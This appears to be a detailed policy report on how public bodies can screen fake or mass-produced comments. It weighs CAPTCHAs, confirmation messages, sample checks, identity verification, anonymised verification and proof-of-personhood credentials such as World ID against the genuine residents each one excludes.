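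Bot tests cost the council little too. Google's reCAPTCHA is free for up to 10,000 checks a month, then costs a flat $8 for up to 100,000, according to *reCAPTCHA v2 vs v3 vs Enterprise* (Aleinikov, 2026).

The South Coast district is considering human verification for every submission, Planning Magazine reports. A CAPTCHA works only on a web form, so the district would have to stop taking comments by ordinary email or answer each email with a link to a test. The test would show at most that a person sent the comment, so a worker paid to type in stolen names would pass. It might also block a resident who can't use a keyboard and has an AI agent fill in forms for her.

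### Residents who can't pass

CAPTCHAs shut out some of the people public bodies have the most trouble hearing from. In the winter of 2023–24, the accessibility organisation WebAIM surveyed 1,539 people who use screen readers, the software that reads web pages aloud. *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results* reports that they found CAPTCHAs the most problematic item on the web by a notable margin, and that the ranking of problems had barely changed in 14 years. The sample wasn't random, but it's hard to think of a bias that would explain such a steady result.

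A screen reader can't describe the picture in a CAPTCHA, because a description would also give programs the answer. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft from the organisation that sets web standards, lists other people who struggle, including people with dyslexia, who find distorted letters hard, and people with dyscalculia, who find arithmetic puzzles hard. Many tests also assume that everyone reads English. W3C cites an average of 32 seconds to complete a CAPTCHA. That is a small nuisance for most people, but disabled users who succeed probably take longer.

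The usual remedy is an audio version, which doesn't help people who are both deaf and blind and works poorly for everyone else. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven audio CAPTCHAs already in use on 63 people, over half of them visually impaired. On average, people passed on their first attempt 62 percent of the time, but only 23 percent of the time with Google's version. AI solvers passed 42 to 50 percent of the time.

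By November bot tests were doing worse against AI. In *When Being Wrong Is Right* (Bao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the strongest AI attacks passed nine earlier audio tests 45 to 100 percent of the time. Bao and colleagues propose tests that use sounds people reliably mishear and accept the human mistake as the right answer. Two such tests used together let through at most 3 percent of machine attempts, but they also rejected 24 percent of people.

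W3C welcomes invisible tests because they spare visitors a puzzle, but it warns that some collect a lot of data about each visitor. Someone who uses a privacy browser to complain about the police may reasonably dislike this, and the test may give them a poor score because of the browser. New Zealand Government web guidance recommends avoiding CAPTCHAs where possible. A council that uses one should also offer a puzzle-free way to submit comments, such as a phone number that a clerk answers.

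### Confirmation by email, text or post

A confirmation message asks the person named to confirm that they sent a submission before it counts. Suppose a forger files an objection as Margaret Ellis and gives her real email address. Ellis receives a message that quotes the objection and asks whether she sent it. If she says no, the council learns of the forgery, and if she doesn't reply, the objection stays unconfirmed. But if the forger opens a new mailbox in her name and gives that address, the message goes to the forger, who confirms the objection.

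Quoting the whole text in the confirmation message also tests whether the person endorses it. A campaign supporter who pressed a button in an appeal about energy bills would see, perhaps for the first time, the letter that went to a regulator in their name. The message should link to a page with "yes" and "no" buttons, because some email security software opens every link automatically and could otherwise confirm a submission that nobody has read. The council should also cap how many messages it sends to one mailbox, or people could use the form to pester a neighbour.

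A code sent by text message works the same way, except that phone numbers are harder to get in bulk than mailboxes. Attackers can still rent phone numbers. Residents with only a landline can't receive the code on some systems, and a family may share one phone.

A posted letter is slower, but it's the only one of the three that checks an address. A letter to an invented neighbour either comes back or reaches an occupier who has never heard of the person. Delivery doesn't prove that the named resident opened the letter.

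Rate limits, bot tests and confirmation messages all block some genuine people. If 15 percent of senders miss the confirmation message, a consultation with 400 real comments loses 60, probably from people who seldom check email. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Planning Magazine that more guardrails would discourage people from taking part. A public body can reduce the harm by listing unconfirmed submissions separately and still reading them. An English planning authority probably has to read them anyway.

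Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed by the same magazine, suggests asking only for a small detail, such as a ZIP code. Anyone can look one up, so it proves very little, but it helps staff sort local comments from distant ones without collecting much personal data.

### Asking a sample of the people named

If a body only wants to estimate how many names in a large set of submissions are false, it can ask a random sample of senders whether they made the submissions, rather than writing to everybody.

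Three of the five replies at South Coast were denials, which is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of names that were false runs from roughly 15 to 95 percent. If 15 percent of the names were false, five replies would include three or more denials only about once in 40 tries, and if 95 percent were false, three or fewer denials would be about as rare.

That calculation treats the five people who replied as a random selection, but they chose to reply. The other 170 people, or 97 percent of those contacted, didn't answer. The share of false emails in the sample could therefore be anywhere from under 2 percent, if all 170 had sent their emails, to 99 percent, if none had.

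A small sample of replies can put an upper limit on the share of false names, provided that the replies are random. If a share p of the names is false, the chance that n random replies contain no denial is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 5 percent and 59 replies, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent, so 59 replies without a denial would make a false share above 5 percent unlikely. Ruling out 10 percent with similar confidence takes 29 replies, and ruling out 1 percent takes 299. These numbers are nearly the same for 2,000 submissions as for 200,000. One denial among the 59 would raise the upper limit to about 8 percent.

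The right sample size also depends on what the body needs to know. Unmitigated Risk compares its analysis of the Washington sign-ins to a risk-limiting audit, where election officials check enough ballots to be confident that errors didn't change the result. The analogy fits a sample check better, because an audit compares the count with real ballots and the blogger had only a list of names. About nine in ten of the "con" names would have had to be false to erase the margin. If that many were false, four or more of ten random replies would come from genuine senders only about 1 percent of the time.

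Most of the effort should therefore go into getting answers rather than contacting more people. At South Coast's reply rate, getting 59 replies would require writing to more than 2,000 people, and the replies still wouldn't be a random sample. It would be better to pick 100 names and follow up with them persistently.

- Write within days, while people still remember what they sent.
- Quote the submission and ask one question that takes a single click or a tick on a prepaid card.
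- Send a reminder, then telephone or write by post to anybody who hasn't answered.
- Use the languages that residents speak, and give a public phone number where they can check that the message is genuine.
- Keep the wording neutral. After supporters of the Washington tax blamed bots, opponents posted "I'm not a bot. I signed in CON.", according to Washington Senate Republicans.

If 60 of the 100 answer and nobody denies sending the submission, up to 40 could still be false, so the body should try those who didn't answer a second and third time. It should also get contact details from a source other than the submission, such as the electoral roll where the law allows that use, because a forger who created the mailbox will confirm the submission. It should sample emails sent through a campaign platform separately from the rest, since the share of false submissions may differ a lot between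 the two groups.

### Limits on what one person can take up

Some bodies limit how much of their time any one person can use. This works best in a meeting room, where the chair can see that a speaker is a real person and has already had three minutes, without asking for a name. Online, the chair can't see this, and if a council gives out ten speaking slots in order of arrival, a program can take all ten in a second under ten names. Drawing the speakers by lot, with one entry per phone number, would at least remove the advantage of registering first.

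For planning objections, a council can count objectors instead of emails, so the Midlands resident's 500 messages would count as one objection. This would save officers little reading, because they can ask for a summary but probably can't insist on one.

Public records laws can limit large or frequent requests. In the UK, an authority can refuse a request that would take too long to answer, which for a council has meant more than 18 hours of work. Similar requests can be counted together towards the limit if they arrive within 60 working days from one person or from people who appear to be acting together. In Illinois, somebody who makes 50 requests in a year, 15 in a month or seven in a week becomes a "recurrent requester", and the public body has 21 working days to respond instead of five. Requests from news, non-profit and academic organisations generally don't count towards these totals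 if their main purpose is to inform the public.

The objection to such limits is that people who file many requests often have good reason to. A resident may file a twentieth request about a contaminated site because the council answered the first nineteen badly. A cap that counts follow-up questions would reward the council for those bad answers. Reporters also need many documents, and an exemption for news organisations can leave out a local blogger who does the same job. Limits on staff hours seem fairer than limits on the number of requests, because twenty simple questions may take less time to answer than one huge one.

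A cap also places the greatest burden on people who sign their own names, because anyone who uses many names avoids it unless staff can show that the requesters are acting together.

### What each measure costs

The estimates below are for 20,000 submissions and assume 5 cents for a text message, $1 for a printed and posted letter and $40 for an hour of staff time. A zealous resident is one real person who sends hundreds of submissions under their own name. A paid campaign gathers clicks from supporters and may add some people's names without their consent. A determined attacker will spend money to get submissions that appear to come from thousands of people.

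| Measure | Cost to the body | Delay to a resident | One zealous resident | Paid campaign | Determined attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per network address | A few hours of setup | None, or up to a day on a shared connection | Slows them on a web form, not by email | Little effect if supporters use their own devices | Rents more addresses |
| CAPTCHA or invisible score | About $8 a month | About 32 seconds for a puzzle; some disabled people never pass | No effect | Stops simple scripts, not supporters | Pays $20 to $60 for human solvers |
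| Email confirmation | A few days of setup | A minute or two | One voice per mailbox | Removes borrowed names with real addresses, and some careless clicks | Creates mailboxes |
| Text confirmation | About $1,000 | A minute or two | One voice per phone | Much the same as email | Rents numbers, at a higher price |
| Letter to everyone | $20,000 plus handling | A week or more | One voice per named person | Removes most names that didn't consent | Needs control of post at real addresses |
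| Sample check of 100 people | About $900, with 12 minutes of staff time each | None, except for those asked | No effect | Measures the false share | Found out if the body uses independent addresses |
| Cap per person | Staff time to group submissions | None, or a longer wait for records | Works well | No effect, since each supporter is a person | Uses many names |

To get past the address limit, the CAPTCHA and email confirmation together, an attacker would need about a dozen rented connections, the paid solvers and a web domain or two for the mailboxes. These would probably cost under $200 in total. A clerk might notice thousands of confirmations from one unfamiliar domain, and the attacker would then have to buy accounts with a well-known email provider, which cost more. A sample check by post is harder to get around because the attacker doesn't know which 100 residents will get a letter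 and can't answer their mail.

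## What does verified identity cost, and whom does it keep out?

*Verified identity* means a check that ties a submission to a named, documented person or address, such as a letter posted to Margaret Ellis on Mill Road. Weaker checks require only a postcode, while stronger ones require a passport and a photograph of the sender's face. Stronger checks let fewer forgeries through, but they cost more, leave the council with more personal data to protect and turn away more real residents.

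### Eight checks, from a postcode to the town hall counter

A self-declared postcode costs nothing to collect, but it helps staff sort letters only if the senders are honest. A writer for Waag, a Dutch research institute, found Paris's participation platform so easy to use as an outsider that it seemed hostile outsiders could easily influence it.

An address match checks whether an address exists in a postal database. This catches an invented street, but a forger can copy a real address off a map. Some councils instead ask for information only the household should know, such as the reference number on its council tax bill. Socitm, the association for digital staff in British local government, classes this as a low level of assurance and notes that it works only for people who already have a record with the council. A lodger, or a tenant whose landlord pays the council tax, would not have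 this number.

For a roll match, staff compare the name and address with a list such as the electoral roll or the school's list of pupils and their parents. A match shows that the named person exists and belongs to the group, and it lets staff count each name once, but it doesn't show that this person sent the comment. In the Polish city of Elbląg, people had occasionally used others' personal data to vote in the participatory budget, in which residents choose projects for the city to fund. Then the city found forged votes on a scale it had never seen before and reported them to the police and prosecutors.

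The electoral register also misses many residents. The UK's Electoral Commission estimated in 2023 that it included about 95 percent of people who own their homes outright, but only 65 percent of private renters. People in danger, such as those fleeing a violent partner, can register anonymously, so checking names against the register would miss them too. British law restricts the full register to certain purposes, and a council would have to check that verifying submissions is one of them.

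A code sent by post works like a confirmation letter, except that the comment counts only once the resident enters the code on the website. A landlord who collects the tenants' post could still answer for them. Madrid's Consul and Barcelona's Decidim, both participation software, support codes sent by post, so a council that uses either one needn't build the check itself. But someone who comments in the last week of a 21-day planning consultation may not get the code in time, so the council would have to accept the comment provisionally.

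A government login sends the resident to a national sign-in service, which checks their identity once and then passes details such as a name and date of birth to the council. The council can then tell who holds the account, but it can tell where they live only if the service passes on a current address.

In an identity document check with a face match, the resident photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a selfie, which software compares with the document. Commercial services charge roughly $1 to $3 per check. Credas, one supplier, reports in *Nearly 9 in 10 digital ID checks now pass first time* that 89.3 percent of checks go through without further intervention and 6.9 percent fail. Those checks cover customers of regulated firms, who usually need to pass to get the service they want. A resident commenting on a bus stop is more likely to give up. A passport also carries no address.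 The FBI warned in December 2024 that generative AI makes identity documents easier to forge.

A digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds documents signed by their issuers. A resident can use it to share the name and address from a driving licence without sending a picture of the whole card. Residents can also come to the town hall, where a clerk compares a document with the person holding it. The clerk needn't keep a copy, but people who work shifts, care for someone or live far from the office may not be able to come.

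None of these checks shows who wrote the text, and they are evidence that the sender endorses it only if the sender has to confirm the full text. A login doesn't strictly prove that the sender is human, because a resident could let an AI agent use the account. The estimates below again assume that a letter costs $1 and an hour of staff time costs $40.

| Check | What it proves | Cost for 1,000 comments | Data the body then holds |
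|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared postcode | Nothing | Nothing | Postcode |
| Address match | The address exists | Under $100 | Full address |
| Electoral-roll or school-roll match | The named person exists and is eligible | About $700, if a tenth of the names need ten minutes each | Name and address, and for parents a link to a child |
| Code by post | Eligibility and, fairly well, attribution | $1,000 plus handling | Name and address |
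| Government login | Attribution and uniqueness | Setup costs, where a council can join at all | Name, date of birth and an account identifier |
| Identity document with face match | Attribution and uniqueness; eligibility if the document shows a current address | $1,000 to $3,000 | Images of documents and faces, unless only the supplier keeps them |
| Digital identity wallet | Much the same as a document check | Setup costs, then little | Only the details requested |
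| Appearing in person | Humanness and attribution; eligibility with proof of address | About $3,300, at five minutes each | As little as a tick on a list |

### Digital identity schemes at the end of 2026

Logins and wallets could make strict checks cheap, but only where most residents already have them and the council is allowed to use them.

The European Union required every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three countries had delivered one and the other 24 would miss the deadline. In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official said on 2 December that practically no country would meet the deadline and expected a launch in the first half of 2027. The accounts may differ because the European Commission was still working on the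 certification requirements, so a country could have an app that was not yet certified.

The EU Digital Identity Wallet will be voluntary for residents. The duty to accept it applies to certain services that require electronic identification, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* from Estonia's information systems authority (RIA). A council that takes comments without asking for identification probably won't have to accept the wallet.

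In the UK, GOV.UK One Login gives people one account for central government services. *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that it had more than 23 million users by September, which is well under half of all adults. It is free for government services to use, but *About GOV.UK One Login* says it is available to central departments and agencies, and invites other organisations to ask. Work on extending it to councils has gone no further than a completed study with 50 local authorities, and Government Digital Service's *Local government* doesn't mention One Login among its next steps. That page does say councils can use Notify, which sends emails, texts and letters. An English council could therefore send codes by post through Notify today, even though it can't use One Login.

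Councils don't seem to want strict identity checks for everything. The housing ministry's *Key learnings from GOV.UK One Login discovery research for local government* reports that they asked for the "lowest necessary barrier to entry" for each service, with identity checks only when needed. They also worried about residents' trust. According to the *GOV.UK One Login privacy notice*, One Login runs a fraud check with Experian, a credit reference agency, to prove someone's identity. That is reasonable for a pension claim, but some people would find it odd to require it for a comment on a bus lane.

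Driving licences on phones are spreading state by state in the United States. Oklahoma became the sixteenth state to allow them in Apple's wallet app, but MacRumors' *iPhone Driver's License Feature in Apple Wallet Just Launched* (2026) called the number of places that accept them "still quite limited". At the end of November, Chen (2026), in *Apple Wallet Driver's License States*, counted 28 states whose residents still needed an alternative to a phone licence at airport checkpoints. Two states have said they won't support Apple's version any time soon, according to Christoffel (2026), in *These US states just said ‘no’ to Apple Wallet driver’s licenses*. A small council could accept a phone licence as one option, but in most places few of the people who want to comment could use it.

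Outside countries with a history of mandatory identity systems, digital identity succeeds only if people find it useful, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity*. Few people will create a digital identity to object to a loft extension, so a council can't rely on residents having one until they need it for banking, tax or benefits, as most people in Estonia and Finland do.

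### People who can't pass

Most adults have some photo identification, but enough lack it to matter. A 2023 University of Maryland survey estimated that nearly 29 million voting-age US citizens had no current driving licence, and that over seven million had no current government photo identification. In Britain, a 2021 government survey found that about 4 percent of people had no photo document in which they were still recognisable. The *Digital Identity Sectoral Analysis Report 2026* (2026), an official UK study, found that 23 percent of respondents had never used a digital identity service. Of those non-users, 13 percent, or about 3 percent of all respondents, gave a lack of documents as a reason. More non-users preferred physical identification or had never needed to prove who they were.

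People who hold an identity document can still be kept out by a thin record in UK databases, low digital skills or confidence, or limited internet access, according to Williams's (2026) presentation on One Login. The service has responded by adding routes. People can prove their identity at a Post Office or by answering questions online, and a £4.7 million contract will let them use information from their bank (McConvey, 2026, *UK adds open banking to GOV.UK One Login identity verification*). Even so, a minister told Parliament that the service's contact centre took just over a million enquiries about One Login between October 2024 and early 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Electronic Government*). A council with two clerks can't offer all those routes or answer that many questions, so its own check would probably exclude a larger share of people.

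Identity checks are a particular problem for school boards because many teenagers can't pass them. Only 4 percent of people under 17 had enough of a financial or government record for One Login to identify them, and 46 percent had no phone number, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK One Login faces barriers to adoption* (2024). Users aged 13 to 17 were 20 to 33 percent less likely than average to be able to prove their identity. A board that wants pupils' views on a new timetable would do better to check names against its own roll.

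The choice of identifier can also exclude a group by accident. Polish cities often ask participatory budget voters for a national identification number (PESEL). UODO, Poland's data protection office, points out that this excludes residents without one, such as foreign nationals. Its president, Wróblewski (2025), told Poland's deputy ombudsman that the office has concerns about the lack of comprehensive rules on personal data in these votes.

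### What happens to participation

No published study seems to measure how many people signed up or voted on a civic platform before and after it added or dropped an identity check, with everything else unchanged. The best available evidence comes from platforms that chose a level of checking and mostly kept it.

Strict identity checks don't prevent mass participation where everyone already has the means to pass them. Since 2012, Finns have been able to support a citizens' initiative online by identifying themselves with their bank login. A 2013 initiative on same-sex marriage needed 50,000 supporters within six months and got more than 100,000 on its first day. Estonians sign petitions to their parliament with the same digital signature they use for contracts.

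Results from Spain point the same way but are harder to interpret. Residents of Lleida voted in the city's 2018 participatory budget with a Catalan mobile identity. Turnout rose by almost half to 3,023 people, mostly through electronic votes, according to AOC, the public agency behind that identity. But this was the budget's second year, so more people may have heard of it, and the total was still only 2.65 percent of residents over 16. Barcelona's first citywide participatory budget drew 64,571 people aged 14 and over, of whom 11,970 took part in person, according to Decidim's *Participatory Budgets 2020-2023 in Barcelona*. If the city had offered only a website, it might have lost nearly a fifth of participants, even though the pandemic had pushed the process online.

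Light checks let in more forgeries, though not always enough to matter. The UK Parliament's petitions site asks for a name, an email address and a postcode. In 2016, staff removed about 77,000 signatures from a petition for a second referendum on EU membership, which had attracted more than four million. Nobody knows how many genuine people a stricter check would have deterred.

When England began to require photo identification at polling stations in 2023, the Electoral Commission found that at least 14,000 people, or 0.25 percent of those who tried to vote in person, were turned away and didn't return. In a survey, 4 percent of non-voters said the requirement was the reason. The first figure excludes people who stayed at home, and the second relies on respondents' own explanations. An identity check would probably keep a larger share of people out of a public consultation, since people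 care more about voting and polling stations have staff to help them.

A lack of identity checks can also discourage people from taking part. Elbląg's officials argued that residents would have been more discouraged if the city had announced results that included the forged votes.

### People with reasons to fear being named

Some residents could pass any of these checks but would still stay silent. A tenant who reports mould may worry that the landlord will find out. Someone who works for the developer, or for the contractor that runs the council's care homes, may know more about a proposal than anyone else who comments, and may lose their job for commenting. These people mainly fear having their names published, so they may accept a check if only the clerk sees their identity.

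For undocumented parents, the problem is fear of the government itself. US public schools must accept children whatever their immigration status, so a school board can match a parent to the roll without asking for an identity document. But immigration officials could be interested in a record of who commented and who couldn't produce identification. In 2025 the US health department gave immigration authorities personal data about people enrolled in Medicaid. A parent who knows this has good reason to doubt a board's promise to use names only to check comments.

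People who criticise a public body must trust their names to the official they're criticising, or to one of that official's colleagues. For a teacher, the school board is also the employer. Checking a parent's name against the school roll adds to the risk, because it links a complaint about the head teacher to a particular child. The body can reduce these risks by having someone else run the check, such as the county clerk or a neighbouring council, and by withholding the names from the people who make the decision. In California, the Brown Act's protection for unnamed speakers would probably rule out a strict identity check at meetings.

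### Verified to the clerk, anonymous to the public

One compromise is to check who people are but publish their comments without names. Planning Magazine suggests granting anonymity after validation as a way to get franker responses. It could work like this:

1. The form stores the comment in one place and the sender's name and address in another, with a random number linking them.
2. The clerk or an outside supplier checks the identity and records only whether it passed and which group the sender belongs to, such as residents or parents.
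3. The council publishes the comment with a label such as "verified resident".
4. The council deletes the names once the time for a legal challenge has passed, if records law allows.

Taiwan's petition site, Join, does something similar with a lighter check, verifying users by phone but letting them appear under a pseudonym. In 2017 one user started a petition against disposable plastic tableware that gathered the 5,000 signatures needed for an official response. The user turned out to be a 16-year-old student, who might not have tried if the site had required her to publish her name.

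Verifying people's identities creates records that can be stolen. From 2007 South Korea made large websites verify users' identities before they could post, though people could still post under nicknames. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two sites owned by the same company. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule the following year, finding no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts. Public bodies are vulnerable too. In 2021 hackers got into the systems of the UK's Electoral Commission, which held the names and addresses of about 40 million voters, and the commission didn't notice for more than a year. A list that links names to opinions would be more sensitive than the voter register. Kelly Hickler, the planner who favours asking only for a ZIP code, told Planning Magazine that fear of leaks can discourage people from commenting.

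The council may also have to hand over the list of names. A journalist could request it under a public records law, a developer could demand it in a lawsuit, or an investigator could get a court order for it. Exemptions protect some personal information, but they vary, and a clerk shouldn't promise anonymity when a judge could order disclosure. The safest approach is to have a supplier return only a pass or a fail, so that the council never receives the names. The supplier will still have them, so the contract should require it to delete them.

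Hiding names also removes the safeguard that exposed the false Washington sign-ins, because people can no longer check the list for their own names. A council that hides names should send a receipt to the address it has on record, or let residents ask whether anyone has commented in their name. In English planning, the halfway design would also keep an applicant from seeing which neighbours had objected.

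### When a check removes more forgeries than residents

Whether a check is worthwhile depends mostly on how many fakes there are. Suppose a check lets through 70 percent of real residents and 1 percent of fakes. The 70 percent is a reasonable assumption, because if one resident in five gives up when asked for a document and 89 percent of the rest pass, about 71 percent get through. The table shows the effect of these rates on 500 real comments mixed with different numbers of fakes.

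| Fake comments | Real share before the check | Real share after | Residents silenced | Fakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9 percent | 87.5 percent | 150 | 4,950 |
| 500 | 50 percent | 98.6 percent | 150 | 495 |
| 150 | 77 percent | 99.6 percent | 150 | about 149 |
| 50 | 91 percent | 99.9 percent | 150 | about 50 |

With 5,000 fakes, the check leaves 350 residents and 50 fakes, so a useless total becomes mostly real. With 50 fakes, it silences three residents for every fake it removes. It breaks even, silencing one resident per fake removed, when fakes number about 30 percent of the real comments. Some councils will think silencing a resident is worse than letting in a fake, and they would need more fakes before the check seemed worthwhile.

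A 1 percent pass rate for fakes is realistic only for strict checks. If a postcode box let through 95 percent of residents and 90 percent of fakes, the number of fakes would fall from 5,000 to 4,500, and the share of real submissions would rise only from 9.1 to 9.5 percent.

The residents kept out also won't be a random selection. Suppose that 100 of the 500 are tenants and 90 of them support a plan to inspect rented homes, while 170 of the other 400 do. True support is 260 out of 500, or 52 percent. Then 50 fake comments arrive, all opposing the plan, and apparent support falls to 47 percent. The council brings in the check, which 40 percent of the tenants and 77.5 percent of the other residents pass, or 70 percent overall. Nearly all the fakes disappear, but support among the remaining comments is only 48 percent, so they still show a majority against a plan that most of the 500 support.

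A council can avoid much of this harm by treating unverified comments like unconfirmed ones, which are read but left out of the total. The 150 residents would not be counted, but they could still tell the council about the mould. The council should also estimate how many comments are fake before it asks everyone for identification. Checking a sample of 100 names costs about $900, and if almost none are forged, the council can leave the form as it is.

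## Can people prove they are real and unique without being identified?

A council that checks identities learns every commenter's name, although often it only needs to know that 400 comments came from 400 different residents. *Proof of personhood* is meant to show that a sender is a real and unique person without revealing which person. Polling stations do something similar on paper when a poll worker crosses a voter off the list and the voter casts a ballot with no name on it. Doing the same online, for dozens of consultations a year, takes specialized mathematics.

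*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital certificate that must meet two requirements. The issuer must give each person at most one, and must make it expire or recheck the holder periodically so that stolen and borrowed credentials stop working. The holder must also appear under a different pseudonym at each service, with no way for anyone to link the pseudonyms, even if the issuer and all the services pool their records. The paper lists public comment among the uses governments could promote. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the largest scheme of this kind, though the paper endorses no particular system.

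The approach relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, and in 2024 it could do neither. A CAPTCHA gets weaker as AI gets better at puzzles, but a credential that requires a visit to an office doesn't. The cryptography stays secure only if issuers replace methods when researchers find weaknesses in them.

### How the tag works

Suppose Margaret Ellis wants to comment on a zoning case on Mill Road.

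1. She enrols with an issuer, which checks that she is a person it hasn't enrolled before. It notes that it has used her document number.
2. Her phone picks a long random number, the secret, and derives a second number from it, the public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys. The secret never leaves the phone.
3. When she comments, the phone sends the council a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without telling them anything else. The statement here is that she holds a secret matching one of the keys on the list.
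4. The phone also sends a tag, which it computes from the secret and the name of the consultation. Cryptographers call this a nullifier. The proof covers the tag too, so she can't make one up.
5. The council's software checks the proof and looks for the tag among those it has already received.

The issuer doesn't need to record which key belongs to which document, but Adler and colleagues warn that even the time of issue could link the two.

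A zero-knowledge proof lets a phone show that it holds a secret without revealing it. The simplest kind works like a spot check. The phone commits to a scrambled version of its answer, and the council's software picks one of two questions at random. The reply to either question alone reveals nothing about the secret. Someone without the secret can prepare for one question but not both, so each round catches them half the time. After 40 rounds, their chance of getting through is about one in a trillion. Modern versions fit the whole exchange into a single message.

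In a simplified example with small numbers, every consultation has a public number. To make the tag, the phone raises this number to the power of the resident's secret, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. Ellis's secret is 17 and the zoning case is number 2. Two to the power of 17 is 131,072, which leaves a remainder of 75, so her comment arrives with tag 75. If she comments on the same case again, her phone produces 75 again, and the software refuses the second comment or, better, lets it replace the first. The school board's consultation on bell times is number 3. Three to the power of 17 is 129,140,163, which leaves 48, so her tag there is 48. A neighbour whose secret is 18 gets tag 49 on the zoning case.

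With numbers this small, a clerk could try every secret from 1 to 100, find that only 17 gives 75, and work out which school-board comment is from the same person. Real secrets have more than 70 digits, so nobody can try them all. Most recent designs replace the powers with a scrambling function called a hash. A repeat comment still produces the same tag, and a comment in a new consultation still produces an unrelated one.

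The tag has to come from the secret, not from anything other people hold. *zk-X509* (2026), a design based on existing digital certificates, explains that banks and government portals see a certificate's public key whenever somebody uses it, so if tags came from that key, any of them could compute a person's tags and use them to track that person.

The council's choice of label also matters. *BioBind* (2026), a design that combines tags with a biometric check, allows either one stable tag for a whole application or a one-time tag for each action. If a council used the label "Town Council" for everything, anyone could link all of Ellis's comments, and after four or five her neighbours might guess who she was. A separate label for each consultation avoids this, but the council must keep its wording exactly the same throughout. "Mill Road rezoning" and "Mill Road re-zoning" would produce unrelated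 tags, so each resident could be counted twice.

The cryptography hides only the credential. Ellis's comment may identify her if it mentions her clinic appointments, and the council's server still receives her network address. Moser and Louistisserand (2026), who study signature collection for referendums, note that a signature always means yes, so a system must hide even whether a person took part. Protocols that do this generally assume an anonymous connection, which they call a strong assumption. A council that keeps server logs to investigate floods of comments can also use them to identify some of its anonymous commenters.

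### Who could issue the credentials

Governments are the obvious issuers because they already keep lists with one entry per person. Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, and they say British Columbia already issues something similar.

The European Union's digital identity wallets look close to what a council needs, since they must be able to generate a separate pseudonym for each organisation that asks. But *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) points out that the current design also lets a user hold several pseudonyms with one organisation and delete them. One resident could comment, delete the pseudonym and comment again. A limit of one per person is still a listed requirement, but it has no date. The Swiss federal government issues each person several copies of their electronic identity to protect privacy, so that services can't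 match them. A council therefore couldn't tell two copies held by one person from two people, unless it had some other way to count.

Porcelli proposes a way to use the European wallets sooner. One registered issuer would check a person's wallet and sign a batch of tokens without seeing them, and the person would use a token at each website. This would show that somebody with a wallet was behind a visit, but a website couldn't recognise the same person twice, and the issuer would give each person many tokens. Porcelli accepts that comments and votes need a one-per-person pseudonym, which wallets don't yet offer.

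Biometric issuers compare a measurement of each applicant's body with those of everyone already enrolled. This works for people without documents and needs no government list, but it requires people to hand over a measurement they can never change.

In a vouching network, existing members confirm that an applicant is real. This shows fairly well that the person exists, but it is a poor check on whether they have enrolled only once, because someone with two separate circles of friends can get a credential through each. Someone new to a town may know nobody who can vouch for them, and so may be unable to get a credential at all.

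The last method is to have everybody turn up in person at the same time. At a "pseudonym party", each person who comes gets one credential. Nobody can be in two halls at once, so the organisers don't need to check documents or biometrics. A school board could do this at parents' evening, but parents who couldn't come wouldn't get a credential.

### World ID and its regulators

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the biggest attempt at biometric proof of personhood. People look into a metal sphere called an Orb, which scans their irises, and receive a World ID on their phones. The ID can then produce a zero-knowledge proof and a separate tag for each service.

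World's publicity often mixes two totals, the number of people with the app and the number who have had the eye scan. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* reported that the network had 26.1 million IDs but only 12.35 million verified people in April 2025.

| Date | People with an iris scan |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10 million, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks* |
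| April 2025 | 12.35 million |
| April 2026 | 17.9 million, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) |
| July 2026 | Over 18 million, out of 39 million who had joined, according to Eightco (2026), an investor in World |

All of these figures come from the company. Growth seems to have slowed this year, and World's original target was a billion people. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, began laying off staff in June, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), which suggests that people may dislike handing over biometric data and that having to visit an Orb is another barrier. The app became available in more than 150 countries in October, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity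 App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

About 1.1 million of the people verified by April were in North America. If North America here means the United States and Canada, that is roughly one person in 350. At that rate, a town of 20,000 would have about 58 verified people, but the real number is probably lower because the company has concentrated on big cities.

Regulators in several countries have acted against World:

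- In December 2024 a German regulator found that it did not meet European data protection rules and ordered corrective measures, as Davies (2024), in *German watchdog orders Sam Altman’s biometric ID project World to delete data*, reported.
- Kenya's High Court ruled in May 2025 that its data collection was unlawful, citing inadequate privacy assessments and concerns about coerced consent. The regulator confirmed in January 2026 that the company had deleted the data, according to Nairobi Law Monthly (2026).
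- Brazil's regulator upheld a ban in August 2025 because of World's payments for scans, according to OECD's *Brazil Maintains Ban on Iris Scan Payments Amid AI Privacy Concerns* (2025).
- In October 2025 the Philippines issued a cease and desist order, as OECD's *Philippines Halts AI Iris-Scanning Over Data Privacy Violations* (2025) records. Colombia, where nearly two million people had registered, ordered an "immediate and permanent" closure, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*.
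- Thailand blocked the scans in November 2025 and ordered the deletion of 1.2 million of them, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025).
- Spain's regulator sent a warning in February 2026, days before a planned relaunch in Barcelona. PPC Land (2026) stresses that this was neither a fine nor a finding that World had broken the law.

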